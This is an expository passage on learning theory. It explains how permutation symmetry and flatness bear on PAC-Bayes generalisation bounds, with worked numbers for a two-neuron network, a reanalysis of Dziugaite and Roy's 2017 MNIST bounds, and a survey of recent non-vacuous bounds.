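# Permutation symmetry and mode connectivity in neural networks, and what they do to flatness-based generalisation bounds

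## Swappable neurons, minima, flatness and the PAC-Bayes bound

Almost every neural network has permutation symmetry, meaning that swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. Mode connectivity is the empirical finding that a path of well-fitting weight settings often connects two separately trained networks. Both concern the space of possible weight settings, and both matter to the part of learning theory that tries to guarantee, from the training data alone, a limit on how often a network will err on new data.

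Many of these guarantees, known as generalisation bounds, use flatness, which is how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. To compute one, a researcher takes a single trained network, centres a narrow Gaussian distribution on its weights and measures how well random draws from that distribution still fit the data. The distribution leaves out exact copies of the solution elsewhere in weight space and any low-loss paths to other solutions. The practical question is whether including them would change the bound by many percentage points or hardly any.

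### Networks, loss surfaces and copies

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. With one hidden layer of n neurons it computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, b₁ holds the neurons' biases, and each column of W₂ holds the outgoing weights of one neuron. The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

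The vector w contains all the network's weights and biases. The training loss measures how badly the network fits its training examples, and as a function of w it is called the loss surface. Gradient descent moves w downhill on this surface. A value of w that it reaches with low training loss is called a solution, a minimum or a mode.

Now take a permutation matrix Π, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and replace the weights as follows:

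W₁ → ΠW₁, b₁ → Πb₁, W₂ → W₂Πᵀ

The hidden layer now outputs σ(Π(W₁x + b₁)). Since σ treats each coordinate alone, this equals Πσ(W₁x + b₁), the old outputs in a new order. The factor Πᵀ in the next layer undoes the reordering, because ΠᵀΠ is the identity. With L layers of weights, every hidden layer gets its own permutation:

Wₗ → Πₗ Wₗ Πₗ₋₁ᵀ, bₗ → Πₗ bₗ

The permutation is the identity at the input and output layers, since the inputs and outputs have to keep their order. The new weights compute the same function as the old ones.

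Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, write the same action with the transposes the other way round, and note that it is linear and preserves the length of w, since it only rearranges the entries. A copy therefore lies exactly as far from the origin as the original, which matters when a bound depends on that distance. Each hidden layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, and the number of copies is the product of these counts across layers, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) sets out.

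Robert Hecht-Nielsen described these symmetries in 1990. Some activation functions add more. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* treats tanh networks, where flipping the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. In ReLU networks, the output stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by it. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes to symmetry much of the degeneracy of loss surfaces, meaning the large sets of weight settings that have the same loss.

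### Two neurons

The smallest network with a permutation symmetry comes from Gelberg and colleagues. It has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases, and outgoing weights that stay at 1:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

The target is a|x| for some a > 0, with inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10. For positive x, only positive weights contribute, so f(x) is x times their sum. The same holds for negative x and negative weights. A perfect fit therefore needs the positive weights to sum to a and the negative weights to sum to −a. With two weights, the only exact solutions are (a, −a) and (−a, a), and swapping the two neurons turns one into the other. The outgoing weights are fixed, so the neurons can't be rescaled, and the swap is the only symmetry left.

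Its loss surface is simple enough to write down. Averaged over the input range, x² is 100/3, so the mean squared error near the first solution is

(50/3) [ (w₁ − a)² + (w₂ + a)² ]

which is a round bowl. An identical bowl surrounds (−a, a). Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is (100/3)a². Averaging two copies of the same perfect network can thus give a useless one.

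Gelberg and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to the Bayesian posterior of this network, with *a* between 0.05 and 0.2. The Gaussian settled between the two solutions and predicted poorly. The bounds discussed below let the user choose the distribution, so the user can avoid this problem by centring it on one of the solutions.

### Flatness and the length of a description

The usual measure of curvature at a solution is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At (a, −a) both of its eigenvalues are 100/3. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on each weight raises the average loss by s²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues, or (100/3)s² here. The rise is 0.33 for s = 0.1 and 0.0033 for s = 0.01. A flatter solution would have smaller eigenvalues and tolerate more noise. Equivalent copies have the same eigenvalues, so they are equally flat.

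The classic argument that flat minima generalise better is based on description length. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and their 1997 paper *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a sharp solution requires high-precision weights, whereas many of the weights of a flat one can be given roughly, with fewer digits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data, so the flat solution is the simpler network and should overfit less.

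They made this computable by choosing a tolerable training error and centring a box on the solution, with its edges parallel to the weight axes. Δᵢ is how far weight i can move in either direction, with all weights moving at once, before the error exceeds the tolerance. The description length is then the sum of −log Δᵢ over all weights. In the two-neuron network with a = 1, if an output is tolerable when it lies within 20% of the target, each weight can move by 0.2 and the description length is −2 log₂ 0.2 = 4.64 bits. With a tolerance of 2%, each weight can move by 0.02 and the description length is 11.29 bits, an increase of 6.64 bits for one extra decimal place on each of the two weights.

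In addition to large volume, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber required the network's output to be equally sensitive to the permitted error in every weight, because among boxes of equal volume, the one that meets this condition minimises the expected description length of its centre. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) repeats this point, which people often omit when they reduce flatness to a single number.

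Their algorithm minimised training error plus a flatness term, which was a multiple of the description length. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%, ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks trained with the flatness term ended at most 0.25 points above it. But the flatness term also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, so the test does not separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network.

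A year earlier, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) had replaced the box with a Gaussian distribution and found its exact description length. In this setup, a sender wants to transmit a network to a receiver. Before training, the two agree on a distribution P over weights. After training, the sender has a Gaussian distribution Q around the solution.

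1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise weight vector w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w with a code based on P. To a very fine precision t this costs −log t − log P(w), which is a lot. The sender also transmits the corrections to the network's outputs.
3. The receiver, who now has all the correct outputs, reruns the sender's learning algorithm and obtains Q. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver can reconstruct the random bits from step 1, and there are −log t − log Q(w) of them.

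Those random bits arrive as a by-product, so we subtract them from the description length. The precision t cancels, and the net length is, on average, the mean of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over w drawn from Q, which is the KL divergence from P to Q, written KL(Q‖P). A wide Q gives a shorter description than a narrow one because we subtract more bits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) applies the same argument to a uniform distribution over the region around a solution, with the random initialisation as P, and finds short descriptions for regions with a large volume close to the centre of the initialisation.

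The argument remains contested as an explanation of generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental work in which sharp solutions do well on new data, and experiments in which flatness and good generalisation were negatively correlated. A description is also short only relative to some code, and turning its length in bits into an error rate requires a theorem. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most existing theorems of this kind into minima-stability bounds, which exist for a few settings such as two-layer ReLU networks, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to any architecture.

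### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Fix a distribution P over weight vectors, the prior. Draw m training examples independently from one source, and choose a small failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q over weight vectors satisfies

kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m

- Q is the posterior. Anyone may choose it after seeing the data, and it need not be the Bayesian posterior.
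- ê(Q) is the average training error rate of networks with weights drawn from Q, and e(Q) is their average error rate on new data from the same source. The second of these is the unknown.
- KL(Q‖P) is the divergence from the coding argument, in nats (units of the natural logarithm, one nat being 1.44 bits).
- The small kl compares two error rates as if they were biased coins: kl(u‖v) = u ln(u/v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − v)).

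Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits this form of the bound to Maurer. David McAllester proved the first bounds with a KL term in the late 1990s, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the version with the small kl. In 2002 Langford and Rich Caruana computed such a bound for networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks with up to 2.4 million weights and obtained bounds well below 100%. (A bound of 100% or more is vacuous, since every error rate satisfies it.) Dziugaite and Roy use the slightly looser Langford–Seeger version, with ln(m/δ) in place of ln(2√m/δ) and m − 1 in place of m.

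The proof requires a prior P that does not depend on the training data. For a fixed weight vector, the average of exp(m · kl) over all possible training sets is at most 2√m. The proof then averages over weight vectors drawn from P and swaps the order of the two averages, which is valid only if P is the same for every training set. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula extends it from P to any Q by adding a KL(Q‖P) term.

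Breaking the rule gives false guarantees. Dziugaite and Roy trained one network on 55,000 images with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. Their posterior Q had a training error of 11.2%, a test error of 50.3% and a KL divergence of 201,131 nats. If they had set P equal to Q after training, the KL term would have been zero and the formula would have given a "bound" of about 11.8%.

Alquier describes several valid ways to make the prior depend on the data, such as building it on one part of the sample and evaluating the bound on the rest.

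For two Gaussians over d weights, with means μ_Q and μ_P and covariance matrices Σ_Q and Σ_P, the divergence has a closed form:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q) − d + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) + ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q) ]

If every weight has standard deviation s under Q and σ under P, this reduces to

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ]

The first term grows with how far training moved the weights from the centre of the prior. The second grows as the cloud narrows, by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per weight for each tenfold reduction in s (when s is already much smaller than σ). Flatness enters a PAC-Bayes bound through this second term. Alquier explains that training error stays low around a flat solution even when s is fairly large, whereas a sharp solution requires a smaller s, which increases the KL divergence.

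### One set of numbers

This example uses the two-neuron network with a = 1 and m = 100 training examples. A prediction counts as an error if it misses the target by more than 20%. P is a Gaussian centred at (0, 0) with σ = 1, Q is a Gaussian centred at the solution (1, −1) with s = 0.1, and δ = 0.05.

For positive x the output is w₁x, so an error occurs when w₁ differs from 1 by more than 0.2, which is two standard deviations. The same holds for w₂ when x is negative, so ê(Q) = 0.0455 whatever the training inputs are. The KL divergence is 2/2 + (0.01 − 1 + ln 100) = 4.62 nats. The other term is ln(2 · 10/0.05) = 5.99, so the right-hand side of the theorem is 10.61/100 = 0.1061.

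The theorem therefore guarantees kl(0.0455 ‖ e(Q)) ≤ 0.1061, and the bound is the largest v with kl(0.0455 ‖ v) ≤ 0.1061. No simple formula gives it. A crude answer comes from the inequality kl(u‖v) ≥ 2(u − v)², which yields v ≤ 0.0455 + √(0.1061/2) = 0.276. Dziugaite and Roy start from this value and improve it with Newton's method. Writing c for the right-hand side, each step is

v → v − [ kl(u‖v) − c ] / [ (1 − u)/(1 − v) − u/v ]

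The successive steps give 0.276, 0.210, 0.2051 and 0.2050. So, with probability at least 95%, networks drawn from Q have an average error rate of at most 20.5%. The looser Langford–Seeger version gives 22.2%.

Two misprints in the literature could mislead anyone coding this. The appendix of Dziugaite and Roy has the wrong argument in the numerator of the Newton step. Alquier prints the definition of the inverse with the arguments of kl swapped, which would give 0.169 in this example, a value the theorem does not support.

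Since the theorem covers every Q at once, it is fair to try several widths and keep the best.

| Width s of the cloud | Training error of Q | KL divergence (nats) | Right-hand side | Bound on the error of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.317 | 3.26 | 0.0925 | 0.530 |
| 0.1 | 0.0455 | 4.62 | 0.1061 | 0.205 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 5.99 | 0.1199 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 9.21 | 0.1520 | 0.141 |

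The wide clouds make too many errors, while the narrowest makes almost none but has a large KL divergence. Of these four, s = 0.05 gives the lowest bound. Shrinking the tolerance from 20% to 2% models a sharper minimum, because it makes the region of acceptable weights ten times narrower in each direction. Keeping the same training error then requires s = 0.005, which raises the KL divergence by 4.60 nats (equal to the 6.64 bits in the box calculation) and the bound from 0.113 to 0.153.

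The same arithmetic reproduces a published bound at a realistic scale. For a network with 600 hidden neurons that separates handwritten digits into two classes, Dziugaite and Roy report m = 55,000, a training error of 0.028 for Q and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side is 0.0937, and inverting gives 0.161, the bound they report. (Their calculation also includes a term for tuning the prior's variance, which is too small to show in the third decimal.) At this size, the logarithmic term contributes about 10 nats out of more than 5,000, so the bound depends almost entirely on the KL divergence and the training error.

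All these bounds apply to a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. The network at the centre of the cloud can have a different error rate. In the two-neuron example, the centre (1, −1) makes no errors, while the cloud with s = 0.1 errs 4.55% of the time. In the digit experiment, the original trained network had a test error of 1.8% and the randomised one about 3.4%, and the 16.1% bound applies only to the randomised one. Alquier also gives bounds for a single draw from Q, in which the logarithm of the density ratio at the drawn weights replaces the KL divergence. He gives others for the averaged prediction when the loss is convex. Counting errors is not a convex loss, so bounding the error of the original trained network requires a further argument.

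If training had ended at (−1, 1) instead, every row of the table would be the same, because a Gaussian of the same width around that solution makes the same predictions with the same probabilities, and its centre is just as far from (0, 0). The prior gives the two solutions equal weight, but a Gaussian around either one gives practically no probability to the other. Some of the 5.99 nats in the best row therefore come from specifying which solution Q is centred on, even though that choice does not affect any prediction.

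## Computing a flatness-based bound from one trained network

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used a single procedure to compute several bounds, including the 16.1% bound for the digit classifier. They divided the MNIST images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and used 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. All their networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers of ReLU neurons.

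### The procedure

1. Draw random initial weights w₀ and train the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each downhill step from a small batch of examples. Keep a copy of w₀.
2. Centre Q on the trained weights w. Q is a Gaussian with its own variance sᵢ for each weight and no correlation between weights, known as a diagonal Gaussian. (From here on s is a variance. In the two-neuron example it was a standard deviation.)
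3. Centre P on w₀, with one variance λ shared by all the weights.
4. Adjust w, s and λ together by gradient descent to make an approximate version of the bound as small as possible.
5. Round λ to the nearest values on a grid fixed in advance, and keep whichever gives the better bound.
6. Draw many networks from Q and average their training errors.
7. Put that training error and the KL divergence into the PAC-Bayes theorem and invert the small kl with Newton's method.

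Step 4 needs an approximation because the count of errors is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Dziugaite and Roy replace it with the logistic loss divided by ln 2, which is smooth and never smaller than the error count. They also replace the inverse of the small kl with its square-root upper limit. The quantity to minimise is then

L(Q) + √(B/2), where B = [ KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln j + ln(π²m/6δ) ] / (m − 1)

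Here L(Q) is the average logistic loss of networks drawn from Q, and j is the position of λ on the grid. At each step the program draws one set of weights, wᵢ + √sᵢ ξᵢ with ξᵢ standard Gaussian noise, and differentiates the loss with respect to both wᵢ and sᵢ. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 such steps. The bound remains valid despite these approximations because the theorem holds for every Q, so a poor approximation only leads to a worse Q and a looser bound.

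The terms containing j account for tuning λ. The best λ depends on the training data, but the prior must not. λ is therefore restricted to the values 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the bound for the j-th value is allowed to fail with probability 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user may pick the best. At the variance where the optimisation starts, λ = e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, j is about 370 and the choice adds 12.3 nats, while the KL divergences are in the thousands.

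Step 6 needs its own correction because sampling gives only an estimate of the average over Q. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks and allowed an extra failure probability of 0.01 for this estimate. The correction raised the estimated training error by only 0.001 to 0.002. With δ = 0.025 for the theorem itself, each final bound holds with probability 96.5%.

The paper's text and pseudocode give different starting variances, and the text's version, which sets sᵢ to |wᵢ|, is the better one to implement. The pseudocode sets half the logarithm of sᵢ to |wᵢ|, which would make every variance at least 1, although the weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

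### Why the prior sits at the initialisation

Centring P at the origin, the seemingly natural choice that Langford and Caruana made in their 2002 calculation, would make the KL divergence large here. The 471,000 weights of the network with 600 hidden neurons start from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations, so the squared length of w₀ is about 583. With λ = 0.0025, the initial weights alone would contribute roughly 118,000 nats. Re-tuning λ and the means would reduce this, but a bound of 16% allows only about 5,000 nats. If P is centred at w₀ instead, the weights contribute only through the distance they moved after initialisation.

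Centring the prior at w₀ is valid because w₀ is random and does not depend on the training images. Dziugaite and Roy justify this choice by symmetry. The random initialisation determines which of the network's equivalent copies training is likely to approach, so a prior centred there avoids some of the penalty for specifying the copy.

### The results

The table gives all seven networks. T stands for true labels and R for random ones.

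| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Training error of Q | Test error of Q | KL (nats) | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-600 | 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| T-1200 | 1200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| T-300² | 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| T-600² | 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
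| T-1200² | 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| T-600³ | 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| R-600 | 600 | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

In most rows, inverting the kl using the printed training error and KL divergence gives the printed bound to within 0.001. The exceptions are T-1200, where it gives 0.174, and T-600³, where it gives 0.206, so there is a small error somewhere in those rows.

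The bounds are five to six times the true error of the randomised network. A user who tested the network on held-out images could guarantee an error of about 3%. A 5% bound for T-600 at the same training error would require its KL divergence to fall from 5,144 to about 300 nats.

Still, the bounds were remarkable for their time. The VC dimension is a classical measure of capacity that depends only on the architecture. Its best known upper limit for T-600 is 26 million, hundreds of times the number of training images. Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated a bound based on the size of the weights, which became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. The PAC-Bayes bounds grow slowly with the size of the network. T-1200² has five times as many weights as T-600, but its KL divergence is only 1.7 times as large.

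The random-label run is the control. SGD took 120 passes to fit the random labels, compared with 20 for the true ones, and ended with a training error of 0.7%. No narrow cloud near w₀ could reproduce that fit with a small KL divergence, and the divergence came out 39 times as large as for T-600. The 1.352 in the table is only the square-root term. Exact inversion would give 98.9%, which is below 100% but just as useless, because guessing has an error rate of 50% on this task.

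Step 4 adjusts the centre of Q as well as its width, so the final cloud could in principle surround a different solution from the one SGD found. The numbers would then not measure flatness around the SGD solution. On the true labels, the SGD solution lay closer to the new centre than any of 10,000 random draws did. This is weaker evidence that the cloud still surrounds the SGD solution than it may seem, because in hundreds of thousands of dimensions nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at almost the same, large distance from its centre. With random labels, the centre moved a long way.

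### Where flatness enters

Near a solution the gradient is close to zero, so the loss along one weight is roughly a parabola with curvature hᵢ, the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. As in the two-neuron example, noise with variance sᵢ raises the average loss by hᵢsᵢ/2. Suppose the objective is a weighted sum of the loss and the KL divergence, with weight b on the loss, and multiply it by m so that everything is in nats. The part that depends on sᵢ is

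½ b m hᵢ sᵢ + ½ [ sᵢ/λ − 1 + ln(λ/sᵢ) ]

The first term is the damage that the noise does to the fit, and the second is what the KL divergence charges for making Q narrower than P. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives b m hᵢ + 1/λ − 1/sᵢ = 0, so

sᵢ = 1 / (b m hᵢ + 1/λ)

The second derivative, 1/(2sᵢ²), is positive, so this is the minimum. The best precision (one over the variance) is the prior's precision plus a data term proportional to the curvature. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, proves the same formula for full covariance matrices, with the Hessian in place of hᵢ. His lemma puts the weight on the KL divergence instead of the loss, so his β there is 1/(bm).

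Dziugaite and Roy's objective has no explicit b, but differentiating its square root gives an equivalent one, b = 4√(B/2). For T-600, where B is about 0.0940, this gives b = 0.87, so b = 1 is a realistic value for an example. The example here compares a flat direction with a sharp one, using m = 55,000 and λ = 0.0025 (a prior standard deviation of 0.05).

| | Flat direction | Sharp direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
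| Curvature hᵢ | 0.0001 | 10 |
| b m hᵢ | 5.5 | 550,000 |
| Best variance sᵢ | 0.00247 | 0.0000018 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0497 | 0.00135 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.00005 | 3.11 |
| Rise in average loss | 0.0000001 | 0.000009 |

In the flat direction, Q has almost the same width as the prior P and adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. In the sharp direction, Q is 37 times narrower than P, which adds 3.11 nats. Keeping the prior's width there would have saved those nats but raised the loss by 0.0125, which adds 687 nats when multiplied by b m. The transition between the two cases occurs at a curvature of about 0.007, where b m hᵢ equals 1/λ.

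With the best sᵢ, each direction adds a total of ½ ln(1 + b m λ hᵢ) to the objective. Because of the logarithm, making an already sharp direction ten times sharper adds only 1.15 nats. The bound therefore depends mainly on how many directions are sharp, and much less on how sharp they are. The whole KL divergence of T-600 equals the contribution of about 1,650 directions like the one in the table, out of 471,000. Part of that divergence comes from the distance between w and w₀, so most directions must contribute close to nothing.

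This calculation covers only the width of Q, and only along the weight axes. If two weights can change a lot together but very little separately, a diagonal Gaussian needs a small variance for both. Richer posteriors, discussed in a later section, can allow the large joint change.

### How much the variances contributed

Since Dziugaite and Roy moved the prior, the means and the variances and also merged the ten digits into two classes, their results cannot show which of these made the bounds non-vacuous. Pitas separated them. He trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 examples from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. He also made versions of each data set with the ten classes merged into five and into two. The centre of Q stayed at the trained weights throughout, because moving it would mean measuring the flatness of some other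 solution. He then compared three pairs of distributions:

- P centred at the origin, with P and Q sharing one variance for all weights
- P centred at the initialisation, again with one shared variance
- P centred at the initialisation, with a separately optimised variance for every weight in Q

When P and Q have the same variance λ, the KL divergence reduces to ‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ), or ‖w‖²/(2λ) if the prior is centred at the origin. Flatness still affects the bound somewhat, because a flat solution tolerates a larger λ, but the same λ must be used in every direction.

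On MNIST, moving the prior from the origin to the initialisation turned vacuous bounds into non-vacuous ones. Optimising the individual variances then barely improved them. On CIFAR-10, every bound Pitas computed was vacuous. He suggests that the CIFAR networks had overfitted badly, in which case no valid bound could have been small.

The individual variances are still of some use. When Pitas computed them from the curvature, with the formula above, instead of searching for them by gradient descent, the MNIST bounds improved by 5 to 10%, so part of the failure came from the optimiser. Fitting the prior's variances to the data as well improved the bounds by another 5 to 10%. This breaks the rule that the prior can't depend on the training data, so it only shows what a better prior might achieve. Even then, the CIFAR bounds stayed vacuous.

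Pitas drew only 100 networks from Q to estimate the valid closed-form bounds. A rigorous correction for so few draws would add 0.19 to the error, but his plots leave it out. He considers it a technicality because the estimates converge much faster in practice. Omitting the correction is reasonable for comparing methods, but without it the plotted values are not guaranteed bounds.

Both papers are now of historical interest. They show what the basic method could do on small, fully connected networks, and they are the reference point for later work.

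### Non-vacuous bounds in 2025 and 2026

Non-vacuous bounds now exist for convolutional networks and for language models with billions of weights. Most of these bounds depend little or not at all on flatness. Their complexity terms are small because the prior was trained on part of the data, or because what the network learned has a very short description.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) show the effect of a trained prior most clearly in *Bound to Disagree*. They train a network on part of the data, 20% for MNIST and 60 or 70% for CIFAR-10, and centre the prior on the resulting weights. Then they train a Gaussian posterior and compute the bound. The KL divergence is 4.68 nats on MNIST and 1.62 on CIFAR-10, compared with thousands for Dziugaite and Roy on an easier task. The error bounds for the randomised networks are 2.28% on MNIST and 14.04% on CIFAR-10, and their test errors are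 0.82% and 11.33%.

These posteriors are still Gaussians around one solution, so flatness has a formal role in them, but in practice there is almost nothing left for it to explain. The theorem's confidence term is about 10 nats at these sample sizes, which is larger than the KL divergence. Q has barely moved or narrowed relative to P, so the bound is close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network on unseen data.

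Bazinet and colleagues also address the old complaint that such bounds apply to a randomised or altered network instead of the one people use. Their method needs a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound exists. The error rate of the original network can exceed the surrogate's only on inputs where the two give different answers, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

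Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The table shows the bounds for two unmodified networks. The first is a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%. The second is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%.

| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
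| Compressing the network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes with a pretrained prior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Pick-To-Learn, which selects the examples to train on | 3.90% | 57.13% |

The first row gives the tightest bound on both data sets, but that bound is a held-out test in another form. Compression also contributed less than its label implies. On CIFAR-10 the bound was tightest with descriptions of about 30 bytes, and the surrogate barely improved on its pretrained starting point.

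Compression bounds replace the Gaussian with a prior over descriptions. A network that takes C bits to write down gets a prior probability of about 2^(−C), so its complexity term is about C ln 2 nats. Flat solutions may well be easier to compress, because their weights tolerate rounding, but the bound depends on the file length, not on curvature. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, credit Lotfi and colleagues with extending this approach in 2024 to compressed versions of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2.

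*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and trains it by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The bound only has to account for the change to the weights, because the pretrained model counts as part of the prior. Even so, directly applying LoRA, the usual compact format for such changes, gave vacuous bounds.

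Their solution is to train a large update first, then train a second copy of the model to imitate the result with a tiny update. They round each number in the tiny update to one of five values. The theorem's penalty depends only on the final update, not on the search that found it. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, a description of 6,400 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's measured accuracy.

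The guarantee covers the compressed model, which keeps 84 to 97% of the uncompressed model's performance, on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. It requires that the pretrained model did not depend on the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the same degree of compression works for models many times larger.

Other work on language models derives bounds from something other than the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt, using a prior over prompts, and notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on weights are often vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features that a model uses. Its bound on the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For the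 larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but the GPT-2 bound is only narrowly so, and it becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

Than and Phan report non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, and each bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training images are distributed among those regions. For one large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%, their best division gives a bound of 30.0%. These results call for caution because the added term does not depend on the network. With randomly placed regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 classifiers.

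This cannot be right for networks trained on the same images. Dziugaite and Roy recount experiments in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that large networks can fit ImageNet almost perfectly even with randomised labels. Such a network has a true error of 99.9%, because the labels are random across 1,000 classes, yet the formula would guarantee an error of at most about 37%. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training set, but the proof appears to lose that dependence by treating the trained network as fixed. Until someone repairs the proof, these figures should not count as guarantees.

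A smaller group of papers still relies on flatness. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a posterior that is wide where the network's outputs are insensitive to the weights and narrow where they are sensitive, and solve for the best covariance in closed form. If the noise added to the weights rarely changes the outputs by more than a quarter of the margin (the lead of the correct class over the runner-up), the bound applies to the original network as well as the randomised one. Their formulas are comparable to or tighter than earlier ones of this type, which depend on the size of the weight matrices. Such bounds still need to be much tighter, though. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated an earlier one on MNIST and got about 300 million per cent.

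*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) builds flatness into a different family of bounds and tests them on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. It also reports that the flatness term in some existing bounds can become negative when one replaces it with a Hessian-based approximation, and that tuning the noise level then drives the "bound" to minus infinity. The PAC-Bayes procedure avoids this problem as long as one uses the Hessian only to choose Q and computes the training error from actual draws from Q.

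The closest successors to the 2017 calculation are in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compute Gaussian bounds for fully connected networks on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 86% test accuracy. Before computing each bound, they search for the rescaling of the ReLU neurons that minimises the KL divergence. The rescaling leaves each network's function unchanged, but it typically cuts the KL divergence to a quarter of its original value and halves the bound, bringing some vacuous bounds below 100%.

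## Checking whether the flatness measure depends on how the weights are scaled

A bound that changes when the neurons are rescaled partly measures how the weights happen to be scaled. Anyone computing or judging such a bound needs to know which symmetries change its flatness measure.

### Permutations and rescalings

In this section θ is the whole weight vector, while a and w are single weights. A permutation of hidden neurons replaces θ by Pθ, where P is a permutation matrix. Like any rotation or reflection, P preserves all distances and angles. Since L(Pθ) = L(θ) everywhere, differentiating twice gives

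H(Pθ) = P H(θ) Pᵀ

The Hessian therefore has the same eigenvalues at both points, and so the same trace and largest eigenvalue. P also maps a ball around θ to a ball of the same radius around Pθ, with the same losses inside, so measures based on the average or worst loss within a ball are the same at every permuted copy.

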